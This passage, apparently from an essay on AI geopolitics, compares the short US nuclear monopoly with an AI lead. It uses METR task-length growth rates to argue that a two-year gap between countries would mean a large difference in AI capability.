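The nuclear exception also needs qualifying. The important threshold was whether a country had the bomb, but four years as the only country with it gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union.

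Alexander's comparison with the bomber depends on how fast AI improves. He wrote that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI. At the pace METR measured between 2019 and early 2025, the leader's models could complete tasks about 11 times as long as a follower's models could if the follower were two years behind. At the pace of late 2026, they could complete tasks about 100 times as long. Chinese developers have so far stayed much less than two years behind.
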